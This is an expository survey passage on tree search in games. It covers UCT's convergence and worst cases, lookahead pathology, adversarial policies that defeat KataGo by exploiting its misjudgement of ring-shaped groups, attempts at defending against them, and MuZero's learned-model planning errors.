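Go probably has few shallow traps because of how a game is won. A chess game can end abruptly in checkmate, even if the losing player is ahead on the rest of the board. In Go, the winner is the player who controls more territory across the whole board, so one mistake rarely ends the game dozens of moves early. A random rollout also gives a rough idea of who controls more territory. This explanation fits UCT's success in Go, but Ramanujan and colleagues argued it from the rules and did not count traps in Go positions as they did in chess.

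### A guarantee without a deadline

UCT should find the level-5 traps eventually. Kocsis and Szepesvári stated a theorem for problems with a fixed horizon: as the number of iterations grows, the probability that UCT chooses a wrong action at the root falls to zero, at a polynomial rate. They only sketched the proof, and it has a gap. Shah, Xie and Xu (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, point out that it relies on a kind of independence between results that does not hold in a tree, where the search's choices at one position depend on what it has already found below. They proved convergence for a modified algorithm, in which the exploration bonus is proportional to

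$$\frac{n(s)^{1/4}}{n(s,a)^{1/2}}$$

This bonus grows faster for neglected actions than the logarithm in UCB1.

Coquelin and Munos (2007), in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search*, had meanwhile shown how long the search can take to find the best path. Their example is a corridor with an exit at each of D steps. With D = 10, the first exit gives a reward of 0.9, the second 0.8, and so on down to 0 at the tenth, but an agent that takes no exit receives 1. Until the search reaches the end of the corridor, its average reward for passing the first exit stays below 0.9, and only the exploration bonus makes it try again. The same thing happens at every later exit. To reach one step a few more times, the search has to pass the previous step vastly more often, and this effect compounds along the corridor.

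*Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (Orseau and Munos, 2024) corrects a mistake in the original proof for rewards between 0 and 1. By their calculation, a search with the fourth-root bonus needs more than 10¹⁰⁰ iterations to find the reward of 1 when D is 25. Checking every path through a binary tree of that depth takes about 34 million steps. UCT with the usual logarithmic bonus is even slower, and at D = 16 it needs a number of iterations with about 31 billion digits. AlphaZero's selection rule has the same weakness if its network gives both actions equal weight. In this example, a program can avoid these long searches by remembering which exits it has tried, since the rewards never change.

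The guarantee and the worst case are compatible, even for the same form of bonus. Shah and colleagues proved convergence for the fourth-root version, up to constants, and Coquelin and Munos found a double-exponential wait for it. The bonus for a neglected action grows without limit, so the search keeps returning to every action and must eventually reach the end of the corridor. After that it collects rewards of 1, and its average reward approaches 1. The theorem describes this final phase but sets no useful limit on how long the search takes to reach it.

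Neither result predicts how UCT will do in an ordinary game. Kocsis and Szepesvári also tested UCT on random game trees, where it needed about as many iterations as alpha-beta search to settle on the right move. The corridor is an extreme case, designed so that all the early evidence favors the wrong move. For such cases, Coquelin and Munos proposed a much larger exploration bonus near the root. They acknowledged that the search then divides its effort almost evenly between good and bad branches for a time that grows exponentially with depth. This removes much of the advantage of growing the tree unevenly.

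### When more search makes the decision worse

Too much exploration can also lead to worse moves, not just wasted time. In the 1980s researchers discovered artificial games in which deeper minimax searches chose worse moves, a phenomenon they called lookahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) showed that it can occur in UCT too.

The researchers designed "critical win-loss games", in which every position is a win for one side. A player in a winning position always has at least one move that keeps the win. Each of the other moves loses it with a probability called the critical rate. At a rate of 0, no move is a mistake, and at a rate of 1, only one move keeps the win. For each setting, they generated 500 games, started UCT in a winning position, and recorded how often it chose a winning move with budgets from 10 to 100,000 iterations.

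At a critical rate of 1, UCT's decisions got worse with more search, regardless of the exploration constant, the number of moves per position or the scoring method. At 0.9, this happened mainly when there were many moves per position and the exploration constant was high. At 0.5, the effect almost disappeared.

Their formulas for the share of winning positions at each depth show why. Suppose each position has two moves, the critical rate is 1, and the search explores both moves evenly. The good move leads to a won position for the player and the bad move to a lost one. One level further down, 100% of the positions after the good move are wins, compared with 50% after the bad one. The shares are 50% and 25% at the next level, then 75% and 62.5% at the level after that. The gap halves each time, so after ten levels it is about a tenth of a percentage point. Since most positions in a large,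 even tree are near the bottom, the two moves' averages end up almost equal and UCT can hardly distinguish them. At a critical rate of 0.5, the gap shrinks by only a quarter per level.

Nguyen and Ramanujan proved that this can happen even if the evaluator is perfect. For a critical rate of 1 and a budget of N iterations, their theorem guarantees pathology if

$$c \ge \sqrt{\frac{N^3}{2\ln N}}$$

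An exploration constant this large forces UCT to build its tree level by level. A budget of 100 iterations already requires a constant of about 330, compared with the usual √2, but in the experiments pathology often appeared at constants far below that requirement. With a perfect evaluator, a planner could score each move once and pick a winning one. UCT starts with these scores but then averages them with thousands of correct scores from deeper positions, which outweigh them. This is a search failure, because a better move existed according to the planner's own model and evaluator, but a larger budget makes it worse.

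Chess is at least partly like these games. The researchers estimated critical rates for chess positions with Stockfish, a strong chess program, and found rates above 0.9 in about 40–50% of them. But they counted any position with a positive score as a win and any with a negative score as a loss, although many close positions are really draws. This may exaggerate how many moves in chess are decisive mistakes. Their artificial games also keep the critical rate constant, while in chess it varies between positions.

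Minimax had the same problem in these games, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above, so averaging cannot be the only cause. The minimax tests used imperfect scores based on Stockfish's evaluations. With perfect scores, minimax would pass the correct values up the tree, and deeper search could not do harm. In an older family of artificial games, UCT showed little or no pathology.

Nobody has yet shown that UCT gets worse with more search in a real application, and Nguyen and Ramanujan leave this question open. They recommend measuring decision quality at several search budgets before deploying UCT widely.

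## Tree search guided by neural networks: defeats of Go programs

With random rollouts, Go programs reached master level on a small board but no further. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, first combined the rollouts with neural networks and later dropped the rollouts. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one in March 2016. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaZero, learned to play from the rules alone. Programs of this kind now play Go far better than any human, but some of them lose most of their games against an opponent that a beginner can beat.

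### The training loop

AlphaZero's network has two outputs: a policy output, which gives every legal move a probability called its prior, and a value output, which replaces the rollout. Because the search looks ahead, it usually picks better moves than the network would on its own, and AlphaZero uses this difference to improve the network:

1. The program plays games against itself and runs a search before each move.
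2. It trains the policy output to match the results of those searches, and the value output to predict who won each game.
3. It returns to step 1 with the new network.

The next round of searches starts from better guesses and so produces better results. The loop needs no human games, but the network learns only from positions that come up when the program plays itself. If neither side plays towards a certain kind of position, nothing corrects the network's evaluation of it.

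### What a low prior does to a move

The search chooses which move to explore by a rule called PUCT. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, describe a version that amounts to selecting the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{n(s)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

Here P(s, a) is the prior, and n(s) is the number of simulations that have continued from position s. The rest works as in UCT, including the reversal on the opponent's turns.

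UCT tries every move at least once, which takes a lot of computation in Go, where a player may have more than 300 legal moves. PUCT avoids this by leaving unpromising moves untried. Suppose *c* is 1 and 10,000 simulations have continued from a position. An untried move with a prior of 0.1 has a bonus of 0.1 × 100 = 10, while one with a prior of 0.0001 has a bonus of 0.01. If values run from 0 (a loss) to 1 (a win), the first bonus guarantees that the search will try the move, and the second has little effect. The first move's bonus drops to 0.01 only after the search has tried it 999 times.

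The search takes longer to try the unlikely move when the alternatives look better. Suppose the search's preferred move has an average value of 0.7, and the program assigns untried moves a value of 0.6. The unlikely move gets its first visit when its bonus makes up the gap of 0.1, which takes a little over a million simulations. If that visit returns 0.6, the bonus halves, and the second visit comes after about four million simulations in total. The search may therefore never seriously examine a move that looks good only after several precise follow-ups.

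Most moves with tiny priors are bad, and ignoring them lets the program search the rest more deeply. But the program can miss a good move if the network gives it a tiny prior.

### Move 78

Lee Sedol's only win came in the fourth game, where he wedged a stone between AlphaGo's stones in the centre of the board at move 78. According to DeepMind, AlphaGo had estimated a probability of about 1 in 10,000 that a human would play there. Demis Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, wrote on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's mistake was its reply at move 79. The value network gave AlphaGo about a 70% chance of winning at that point, and the estimate fell sharply only around move 87.

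Outside commentators have conjectured that the low prior caused the loss, because the search hardly looked at the move and AlphaGo had no answer ready. The arithmetic above makes it plausible that the search hardly looked at the move. That could explain why AlphaGo allowed the position, but not why it then chose a bad reply while estimating its chance of winning at 70%. Once Lee had played move 78, the next search started from a board that included it, so the move's prior no longer mattered. Something else must have gone wrong by then, perhaps in the value network or in the priors of later moves, but Hassabis did not say which in his remarks. Lee later attributed his win to a bug.

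### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

A single game is weak evidence. Researchers have tested KataGo, an open-source program built on AlphaZero's method, much more thoroughly. Wang and colleagues trained programs, which they called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. KataGo was the strongest publicly available Go program at the time.

An adversary trained by playing repeatedly against KataGo. It learned only from its own moves, since the goal was to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. It could feed any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but it couldn't see the network's weights. In its own search, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. The adversary started with a random network and would have lost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers first matched it with early, weak versions. As it improved, they moved to stronger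 versions, then gave KataGo more and more search.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues produced claimed one corner, scattered stones around the rest of the board, and waited for KataGo to pass. The game ends when both players pass, and under the rules in force KataGo got no points for areas that still contained enemy stones. KataGo lost because of an evaluation error: just before it passed, its value output, without search, put its chance of winning above 99.5%. Some people objected that a human would pass there too, since by human convention the scattered stones are dead and come off the board before scoring. Passing would have been correct under that convention, but Wang and colleagues had switched off KataGo's options for human-style play, and the program had both trained on and been given the scoring rules under which it lost.

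It was also easy to fix. A hard-coded ban on early passing stopped the adversary completely, and even 32 visits per move were enough for KataGo to resist it. (A visit is roughly one simulation.)

The researchers repeated the attack against KataGo with the ban in place. Training the second adversary took 2,223 days of computation on a V100 graphics processor, or 14.0% of their estimate for KataGo's own training. The adversary won all 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans at 4,096 visits per move, but at that setting, this time without the passing ban, it lost 97.3% of 1,000 games. It lost 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million. With only 50 games, the margin of error is wide, roughly 58% to 84% for the last figure. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move even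 on expensive consumer hardware.

Yet the adversary is terrible at Go. A novice on the research team beat it by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. On a public server it played more than 2,300 games and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a beginner's rank. It was at a slight disadvantage in these games because it was still using KataGo's network to predict its human opponents' replies. Better predictions would probably not have made much difference, since the adversary's strategy also did poorly against some other versions of KataGo.

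### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, adjacent stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last empty point next to it. The adversary starts by placing a few stones where they look certain to be captured. KataGo surrounds them with stones that join into a closed ring, and the adversary then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo can still save the ring, often by capturing the small group inside it, and a human beginner might well find the right move. Instead, KataGo plays elsewhere until it is too late to save the ring, and the adversary captures all of it at once.

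In one analysed game, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The adversary began building the small group at move 20 and started to encircle the ring at move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189. In games like this, its estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often falls only one move before the capture.

The researchers also changed a single stone to break the ring. This left the best next moves and the safety of every group unchanged and altered the score by at most a point, but many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently. The closed shape itself therefore seems to cause the network's errors. David Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that programs of this kind have trouble evaluating ring-shaped groups, which are very rare in normal play.

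The weakness is general enough for a person to exploit. Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 out of 15 against the top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, though a human professional with that advantage would almost never lose. Other players have used the same attack against several other leading Go programs.

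KataGo searches with the exact rules of Go, and its objective is to win, as its designers intended. The failure therefore lies in its evaluation and its search. The value output scores the ring of stones as safe when it is not, and the search usually fails to find the capture in time to prevent it.

### Three attempts at a defence

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways to remove the weakness. They trained new adversaries against each defended program, because a program that beats the old adversary may still lose to a slightly different attack. The table gives the strongest results at high search budgets. Compute is the total used to train the new adversary, including any earlier adversary it started from, as a share of the compute used to train the defended program.

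| Defended program | Adversary's compute | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| New program with a vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% |

Wu introduced the first defence in December 2022. A small share of KataGo's training games has since started from positions with rings, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The original adversary won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network, even when the network used only 32 visits. But after further training, the adversary won 47% of its games against that network at 4,096 visits. By the end of 2023, KataGo had received more than twice as much of this training, and Wu then added examples of the newer attacks. The May 2024 network, the latest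 in the tests, still lost 56% of its games at 65,536 visits to an adversary that built larger, oblong rings.

One new adversary, which did not use a ring, set up positions in which KataGo needlessly gave away two stones. KataGo played as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating earlier positions prohibited the recapture. It made this mistake although its network has an input that marks moves forbidden by the rule. The adversary won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits, but it did much worse when KataGo searched more.

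For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo could beat nearly all the attacks it had trained against. The final adversary still won 42% of games at 65,536 visits, using a ring that differed from earlier ones in ways a human would barely notice. A separate adversary, not trained against the intermediate versions, won 81% at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. The defended version was also weaker in ordinary play, losing 66% of games to the original KataGo at 4,096 visits each.

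The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network processes the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods, and Wu had proposed that such a network might learn a local way of judging groups that fails on larger ones. The researchers trained a new Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The program reached about the level of top human players but lost 78% of its games to an adversary at 65,536 visits. Adapting the old adversary took less computation than training the program, and the adversary's compute looks large by comparison only because the program had so little training.

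The convolutional network is therefore probably not the cause, though a much larger transformer might behave differently. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that plays only against itself may learn a way of judging groups that works in its own games, and never face an opponent that exploits the flaws in that method.

### How much does more search help?

Wherever the table gives two figures, the adversary wins less often when the program searches more. Its win rate against the undefended KataGo also fell, from 97% at 4,096 visits to 72% at ten million. One could reasonably argue that the failure is only a matter of how much the program searches.

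There is decent evidence that more search helps KataGo against the adversary. Wang and colleagues took ten games that KataGo had lost with about 1,600 visits per move and returned to the last position in each where it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, its top-ranked move was correct in eight of the ten positions. The adversary's win rate also falls as KataGo searches more, but this is partly because the adversary normally models KataGo as playing straight from its network, which becomes less accurate with more search. An older version of the adversary won every test game when it simulated KataGo's search exactly, and did worse when it did not. Some of the apparent benefit of search therefore comes from the adversary's modeling error, but the ten positions suggest that search also improves KataGo's moves.

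KataGo needed about 2,400 times as much search to lower the adversary's win rate by 25 percentage points. Even with a billion visits per position, it chose a losing move in all five positions tested from games it had lost with a million visits per move.

Training the adversary against stronger search also made its traps deeper. It captured the ring an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game when KataGo used less search, and 8.4 moves after when KataGo used ten million visits. The search corrects the value output only where it reaches the capture, so a trap two moves deeper can take many more simulations to detect. Chess programs fall into shallow traps for a similar reason, but here the evaluator also leads the search to neglect the dangerous lines.

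More search is still useful, since it nearly eliminated the attack with the two gifted stones and the one that dropped to 4%. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the defence experiments, guessed that these two attacks work by delaying the collapse until just beyond what the network can predict, and the effect of more search fits that guess. But the best ring attacks still work against much more search, and an opponent that can keep training has a good chance of finding another attack.

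### Games with a known best move

Nobody can compute the best move in most Go positions, so it is hard to tell how often KataGo errs when no adversary is exploiting it. Simpler games such as Nim have exact solutions. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, in which two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

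The winning strategy is simple to state. If the heap sizes are written in binary, one above another, a player who leaves an even number of ones in every column can always win. With heaps of 3, 4 and 5, or 011, 100 and 101, only the middle column has an odd count. Taking two counters from the first heap leaves 001, 100 and 101, so every count is even.

A neural network finds this rule very hard to learn because, if one heap is hidden, the others give no hint about who is winning, whereas half a Go board usually gives some. Zhou and Riis found that on larger Nim boards, the policy output chose good moves no more often than chance and the value output did no better than guessing. The search then averages these guesses, and the network is trained on the results. On small boards, or near the end of a game, the search can reach the final position and get the right answer without the network. The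 program could handle only boards with fewer than ten heaps, although the researchers would have expected such a program to manage more than fifty.

A Go program is a champion if it wins from the normal starting position, and an expert if it finds the best move in any legal position. KataGo is a champion but not an expert, and its adversaries win by steering the game into positions where it fails to find the best move.

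Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, measured this gap in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp, and found a way to narrow it. They used exact solvers to check the program's moves. In Chomp, players take turns choosing a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below and to the right. Whoever has to take the poisoned top-left corner loses.

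Standard AlphaZero played well on square Chomp boards. It played 60 games each on 9 × 10 and 10 × 11 boards, and none was faultless. Showing the network several recent positions instead of only the current one did not help. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded the policy output for giving high probability to the solver's best moves did help, with the same search and search budget. The table shows how often each version chose a best move, first in full games and then from positions reached by random play.

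| Game | Standard, full games | With solver's moves, full games | Standard, random positions | With solver's moves, random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 85% | 59% | 77% |
| Chomp, 9 × 10 | 61% | 95% | 50% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10 × 11 | 47% | 100% | 40% | 83% |

The large gains in Chomp suggest that the network could represent much better play than it had learned from self-play. Too little search is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for Chomp. The percentages for random positions are rough because there are only 34 to 56 such positions per game.

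This remedy is of limited use in Go, which has no solver to provide the missing training. It is incomplete even on the 10 × 11 board, where it works best. The improved program made no mistakes in 60 full games there, but it still missed the best move in 6 of 35 random positions.

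## Planning with a learned model: MuZero

AlphaZero and KataGo search with the exact rules of their games, but nobody can write down such rules for driving a car or tidying a house. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presents MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns a model from experience and then searches with it. Unlike a search that uses exact rules, MuZero's search can find a plan that works well in the model but fails in the real world because the model is wrong.

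### Searching without the rules

MuZero has three connected neural networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations, such as the last 32 frames of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state.
- The dynamics network takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state.
- The prediction network takes a hidden state and gives a prior for each action and a value, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position.

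MuZero's tree search is almost the same as AlphaZero's. It encodes the current screen or board once, then uses the dynamics network instead of the real game for each further step. MuZero is given the legal moves for the current position, but deeper in the tree it relies on the network having learned to give illegal moves very low prior probabilities. The search can continue past checkmate, and the network is trained to keep predicting the same result after that point.

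To train the networks, the program takes a stretch of recorded play, encodes the first observation, and feeds the dynamics network the next five actions that the agent really took. At each step it compares three predictions with what happened. The predicted reward should match the real one, and the priors should match the search results, as in AlphaZero. The target for the value is

$$z_t = \gamma^n \nu_{t+n} + \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

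where ν is the search's own value estimate *n* steps later. In board games, the target is simply the final result.

This training doesn't require the hidden state to describe the next image. The model can leave out details that don't affect the score, which saves a lot of capacity in a visually complex game. But this also means nobody can check a hidden state by comparing it with the next image.

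The original dynamics network is also deterministic. In the corridor problem with a random door, MuZero could learn that the second corridor is worth 8 on average, but it couldn't plan different responses to a good door and a bad one. Murphy lists later versions that address such limits. Stochastic MuZero handles games with chance, such as backgammon, and EfficientZero adds a training term that pushes each predicted hidden state towards the encoding of the real next observation.

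MuZero matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. It also beat the previous best program in 42 of 57 Atari video games. Schrittwieser and colleagues then varied the search budget after training. In Go, MuZero matched a search that used the real rules, even at ten seconds per move, about a hundred times the training budget. In Atari, more search stopped helping at around 100 simulations, and scores then fell slightly. The researchers suspect the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go.

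### How errors add up

Suppose a model predicts each step correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent. The probability that it predicts 20 steps in a row correctly is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. For 100 steps, the probability falls to about 37%. Raising the accuracy to 99.9% per step would increase the 100-step probability to about 90%.

In practice, a learned model's errors are rarely independent. After one mistake, the model continues from a state that may be unlike anything in its training data, which makes further mistakes more likely. But many mistakes are harmless, such as predicting the wrong colour for a door, which does not change the reward behind it.

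A standard result called the simulation lemma limits how far such errors can distort a value. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the model has the rewards right, and that its probability for any set of next states is off by at most ε. For any fixed policy, the predicted value then differs from the true one by at most

$$\frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the number of steps at which the model can err, and the other reflects how much later reward each error can affect. With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, the bound is 0.9 and the largest possible value is 10. With γ = 0.99, the bound is 99 and the largest possible value is 100, so the lemma provides almost no guarantee.

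Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the usual bounds are quite loose because of how they treat compounding errors. In the example, the probability that the simulated future has departed from the real one by step *t* is at most 1 − 0.99ᵗ. The total discounted reward that could be wrong is therefore at most 0.83 for γ = 0.9 and about 50 for γ = 0.99, which is tighter than the usual bounds. An error of 50 is half the possible range and would still make the estimate useless for most decisions, although this is the worst case.

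### Model exploitation

The lemma applies to a policy fixed in advance, but a planner looks for the policy that scores best in the model, and the model often overestimates that policy's value.

Suppose the safe corridor is worth 6 and the model predicts this exactly, because the robot uses it every day. The building's other corridors are worth 5 each. The robot has rarely entered them, so each prediction has a random, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If there is one such corridor, the planner wrongly chooses it 16% of the time. With ten, it makes the wrong choice 82% of the time. With a hundred, it practically always does, and the predicted reward is about 7.5 while the actual reward is 5.

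This is model exploitation, and a wider search can make it worse, as it can with a faulty evaluator. Data about the options the planner is likely to choose helps more.

*Evolutionary Planning in Latent Space* (Olesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) showed that a model's training data can greatly affect planning in a car-racing game. The planner repeatedly mutated a sequence of 20 actions and kept changes that scored at least as well in a learned model. With a model trained on 10,000 drives with random actions, the car averaged 356 points over 100 tracks. When expert driving replaced half of the random drives, the same planner averaged 765. The random drives contained too little good driving for the model to predict it well. It is unclear from the scores how much of the difference came from the planner exploiting the model's errors and how much from ordinary inaccuracy.

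Expert drives are not always available, so the researchers also retrained the model in rounds, each time adding drives by the agent's own planner. This should reduce exploitation, because when the agent tries a plan that the model overrated, the resulting drive becomes training data that can correct the error.

In *Thinker*, Chung, Anokhin and Krueger (2023) train their agent only on real rewards, so it gains nothing by finding a plan that merely looks good in the model. Before each real action, the agent typically takes 19 steps in the learned model, and it learns which plans to try there. The researchers also limit the search depth because the model may be inaccurate far ahead. In Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the model. This is good evidence that planning helps, but it doesn't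 show how much of the improvement comes from preventing the agent from exploiting the model's errors.

### When a shorter horizon is better

If a planner has an exact model and solves it exactly, a shorter horizon never improves its plans. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* that a shorter horizon can improve plans when the planner has to estimate its model from data. They shorten the horizon by planning with a smaller discount factor than the one in the objective.

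Their explanation resembles the one for model exploitation. Suppose the planner knows the rewards but has to estimate where each action leads. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, so errors in the estimates cannot change its choice. As γ rises, more policies could be the best under some possible model, and chance errors in the data are more likely to make a bad one look best. A short horizon rules out these policies, much as having fewer unfamiliar corridors protects the robot.

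A proof in Stanford's *CS234 ProblemSession1 Solutions* makes the trade-off explicit. If the planner chooses from a set of policies Π, its loss compared with the best possible policy is at most

$$\big(V^{*} - \max_{\pi \in \Pi} V^{\pi}\big) + 2\max_{\pi \in \Pi}\big|V^{\pi} - \hat V^{\pi}\big|$$

where V̂ is the value predicted by the model. The first term is the cost of leaving good policies out of Π. The second contains a factor of 2 because the model can overrate the policy that the planner picks and also underrate the one it should have picked.

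Suppose, using invented numbers, that a long horizon gives up no value but the model's worst error in evaluating a policy is 3, which makes the bound 6. A short horizon might give up 2 but reduce the worst error to 1, which makes the bound 4. If more data later cuts the worst error to 0.5 for the long horizon and 0.2 for the short one, the bounds become 1 and 2.4, and the long horizon has the better guarantee.

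A model can be more accurate in some states than in others, so using a single horizon for all of them is crude. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) presents a method that learns how much model error accumulates around each state and sets the horizon there accordingly. A robot could then plan far ahead in familiar corridors and only a few steps ahead elsewhere.

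### Where MuZero's model is reliable

Given how MuZero is trained, its model should be most accurate for the kind of behaviour in its training data. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested this on two simple control problems, Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft), and on the Atari game Breakout (bouncing a ball against bricks). The researchers trained 20 or 30 agents on each task and compared the rewards that each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the actual rewards.

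The model's predictions for the agent's own policy were almost exact over short horizons, but the error grew steadily with the horizon, even within the five or ten steps that training covered. The researchers then ranked every possible sequence of four or eight actions by how likely the agent was to take it, and found larger errors for less likely sequences. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, models from early in training were also very inaccurate at evaluating the policies that the same agents learned later. This limits what search can achieve, since a planner is unlikely to find a better policy if its model evaluates that policy inaccurately.

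To test how well the model supports search on its own, He and colleagues replaced the value estimates with rollouts inside the model and gave every action the same prior. Search then failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but much less well than with the real dynamics. When they restored the learned priors, search improved on the priors alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, though much less than it did with the real dynamics, and brought no improvement in Breakout.

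In Go, a low prior can make the search miss a winning move. In MuZero, low priors also help by keeping the search away from unusual actions, for which the learned model is least accurate. He and colleagues compared searches in Cart Pole with and without the learned priors, and found that the simulated paths had smaller errors when the search used the priors. However, the priors also mean that the search seldom finds a plan very different from what the agent already does.

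With its value network in place, the full MuZero program clearly outperformed its priors in all three environments, so these experiments do not show that search is useless. But much of the improvement may come from the value network, and He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by giving the program a richer way to represent values and policies.

### What search contributes during and after training

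In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) separated the benefits of search during training from those of search at decision time. They tested MuZero on eight tasks, including Atari games, Sokoban, Go on a small board, and control of simulated bodies. On their scale, a randomly initialised policy scores 0 and the full version of MuZero scores 100.

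| How the program uses deep search | Median score |
|---|---|
| Not at all (one step of lookahead in training) | 46.7 |
| To compute training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7 |
| For both purposes during training | 90.3 |
| For both, and to choose actions after training | 100 |

Most of the gain therefore comes from training, where search produces better examples for the network to learn from. Search at decision time added about 10 points here and 7.4 in a further test on seven of the tasks. The benefit varied widely between tasks, which the median does not show. It was large in Go and in Acrobot, where the agent swings up a two-part pendulum.

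Searching longer did not generally help. With 625 simulations per decision instead of the usual 10 to 50, the median score fell by 4.7 points. Accumulated model error is a plausible cause. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the learned model with the real simulator, more simulations raised the median score by about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled, but the simulator also contains information the player cannot see, such as when the ghosts will become dangerous again.

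Errors in the value network made planning fail even with a perfect model. The researchers replaced the tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior and then picks the one with the highest value. Performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. Value estimates are probably unreliable for actions that the agent rarely takes, and the priors normally keep the search away from those actions. The failure with the simulator was therefore an evaluation error, but in an agent that learns both the model and the value network, it could easily be mistaken for a model error.

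Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes in a small version of Pac-Man and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, after which scores dropped sharply. With the real simulator, search helped more, and scores began to fall only at 3,125 simulations. Even with the simulator, scores levelled off far below what training directly on the new mazes would achieve.

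### Mazes that change after training

When an environment changes, an agent's values and priors can be wrong even if it has a correct new model. Tamassia and Böhmer (2025), in *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes*, isolated this problem by training AlphaZero agents in an 8 × 8 maze and then moving the openings in its walls. The search used the correct new layout, but the network still produced the values and priors it had learned for the old one.

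The maze has two horizontal walls, each with one opening. In training, one opening was on the left and the other on the right. The hardest tests swapped their sides, so the route that was best in training ran into both walls. Standard AlphaZero did very badly in these tests, even with a relatively large search budget. Removing the priors helped in some of the easier tests, but the agent still performed far worse than the researchers' new method.

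This happens because the search corrects outdated values slowly. Walking into a wall leaves the agent where it is and carries no penalty, so only discounting lowers the predicted value. Suppose the network gives a square in front of a closed opening a value of 0.8, while the open route around the wall is worth 0.5. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.95, a simulated path has to include ten bumps into the wall before its discounted value drops below 0.5.

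Tamassia and Böhmer made three changes to the search:

- They set the exploration constant to 0, so the search follows its current best estimates and builds a deep, narrow tree.
- After each real move, they kept the part of the tree that was still relevant instead of starting again.
- They removed any action that led back to a state already on the same simulated path.

The combined method reached the goal by a nearly optimal route in all the test mazes, even with small budgets. Blocking loops mattered most. Without it, the score in the swapped mazes was close to zero at every budget tested. The researchers also started one search next to a wall with a budget of 512 nodes, which is large for a maze of 64 squares. The search reached the goal many times with loop blocking but never got past the wall without it.

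Less exploration helps in an unfamiliar maze because searching deep along one path replaces the old values with the results of real moves sooner. A search that explores more spreads its budget over many short paths and checks each only a few times, so the old values continue to dominate.

The experiments cover small, deterministic mazes in which the agent sees everything and the layout stays fixed during the test. If the maze kept changing, reusing the old tree could do harm. In continuous environments, the designers would have to decide how similar two states must be to count as a loop. *Change of Plans! Adaptive AlphaZero Planning Methods for Novel Test Environments* (Tamassia, 2025) develops a complementary approach that tries to detect where the environment has changed and lowers the value of the affected paths.

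Both approaches need a correct model of the new maze, which a MuZero agent might not have. If its dynamics network still predicted an opening where there is now a wall, the simulated robot would walk straight through, so there would be no loop to block. The agent would have to bump into the real wall and learn from the collision.

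## Planning in 40 milliseconds: tree search and evolution in video games

MuZero's plans can fail because its learned model is wrong. Programs in the General Video Game AI competition, which began in 2014, can simulate each game with the game's own code, so they rarely have this problem. They are instead short of time, with about 40 milliseconds to choose each move.

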